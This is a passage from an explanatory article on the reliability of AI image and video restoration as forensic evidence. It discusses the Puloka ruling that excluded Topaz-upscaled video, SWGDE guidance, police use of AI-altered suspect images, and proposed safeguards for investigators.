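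*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, gives the fullest account. The defence expert, a filmmaker without forensic training, had used Topaz Video AI and the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. He did not know what videos Topaz's developers had trained it on, or whether it was generative. A certified forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the expert's version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the software had added and removed information.

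Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the upscaled video on March 29, 2024. Washington applies the *Frye* test to new scientific methods, which requires that the relevant specialists generally accept them. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that filmmakers use the Topaz software widely, but the judge held that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. He also found that they could not reproduce the process, that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that the risk of confusing the jury far outweighed any value the video had as evidence. The trial went ahead with the original video. In May 2024 the jury found the defendant guilty, and he received a life sentence with no possibility of parole.

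Topaz Video AI upscales existing footage, so this case concerns restoration. It is unknown whether the footage was unfamiliar to the model, because the expert could not describe the training data. As Resch describes it, the ruling rests on the method and its lack of acceptance, not on proof that the software had misrepresented a particular person or movement.

The number of added pixels, which Resch suggests asking experts about in cross-examination, is a limited argument against trained models. A 16-fold increase means that software calculated at least 15 of every 16 pixels, but this would also be true of bicubic interpolation, which forensic analysts accept. The important difference is that bicubic interpolation uses a fixed formula that another analyst can repeat and explain, while a trained model's values also depend on its training examples, which neither side in court may be able to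 inspect.

### Rules for enhanced evidence

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include police agencies, publishes guidance on forensic video. Resch reports that SWGDE lists bicubic interpolation and two similar methods as standard for resizing. In the Puloka hearing, the prosecution's expert testified that the group had cautioned against using AI tools such as Topaz Video AI in casework. One of the group's concerns is that other analysts may not be able to identify and repeat the processing steps.

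An analyst can record the software version, the settings and any random numbers so that somebody else can reproduce the picture. That would meet the demand for repeatability, but it would not make the picture accurate, because a model can invent the same false detail every time.

Resch also discusses the US federal rule on duplicates, under which courts generally admit an accurate copy of a recording as they would the original. A prosecutor might present an upscaled video as such a copy. Resch argues that it is an expert's reconstruction, so whoever offers it should have to prove that the method is reliable. That seems right for generative upscaling, since a video with added detail is not an accurate copy. Resch knew of no published US decision approving generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. However, *Puloka* is a single trial court's ruling, which other courts need not follow.

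A December 2024 US Department of Justice report, which Resch also cites, recommends that developers of forensic AI tools document their training data and test for demographic bias. This matters for restoration because a model trained mostly on faces from one group may fill in a blurred face from another group with the wrong features.

### Altered pictures from police

In early 2026, police in League City, Texas, published a booking photo that an AI design tool had altered. In September, the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, withdrew an AI-clarified image of a suspect and ended the practice.

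We don't know what caused the changes in either case. A design tool may well be a general image generator, which redraws a picture instead of estimating what the camera would have recorded. Clarifying a suspect's image is closer to restoration, but people can also use a general generator for that. So neither case shows that a restoration model failed on an unfamiliar input. Yin and colleagues found that general generators can change a picture's content even when the user asks only for restoration, and restoration models can distort faces too. The distinction therefore matters less to the person in the picture than to an engineer looking for the cause.

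### Damage to evidence without an attacker

Attackers can deliberately make a restoration model produce a false picture, but evidence can also be compromised without an attacker if somebody uses a restored picture as if it were the original recording. A witness who sees a sharpened face may later remember that face instead of the one at the scene. In a passage of the Puloka ruling quoted by Gizmodo, the judge warned of this kind of risk, calling it "a muddling of eyewitness testimony".

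Investigators can also reason in a circle if they use a restored face to find a suspect and then treat the suspect's resemblance to that face as confirmation. If the model invented the shape of the nose, that shape helped to select the suspect, so the resemblance adds no new evidence. Investigators need to check the suspect against the original recording or unrelated evidence, such as phone records.

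Careful inspection does not reliably reveal invented detail. Resch lists signs of generative enhancement, including waxy skin, tattoos that change shape between frames and teeth that appear in a closed mouth, but warns that an enhanced image may show none of them. The experts in the test by Kim and colleagues could not pick out planted hallucinations at all. If somebody has overwritten the original, nobody can check which details the camera recorded.

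Restoration models are still a defensible source of leads. A restored picture might suggest the make of a car or a few possible readings of a number plate, which investigators can then check against other sources. Limits should be much stricter for faces, because a wrong face can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a wrong suggestion about a car mostly wastes time. Releasing a restored face to the public is hard to justify.

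If investigators use such a picture at all, they should keep the original file unchanged and disclose that they used AI. They should also hand over the settings and every version they produced, because the clearest version may be the one with the most invented detail. A bicubic enlargement alongside the restored picture would let others see how little detail the camera recorded.

Before relying on the tool even for leads, a police laboratory could film known people and number plates with the same kind of camera, in similar light, and count how often the restored details are wrong. Resch asks for error rates from footage similar to that in the case. Retraining the model on some of the laboratory's footage and testing it on the rest would show how many of the errors came from its original training data.
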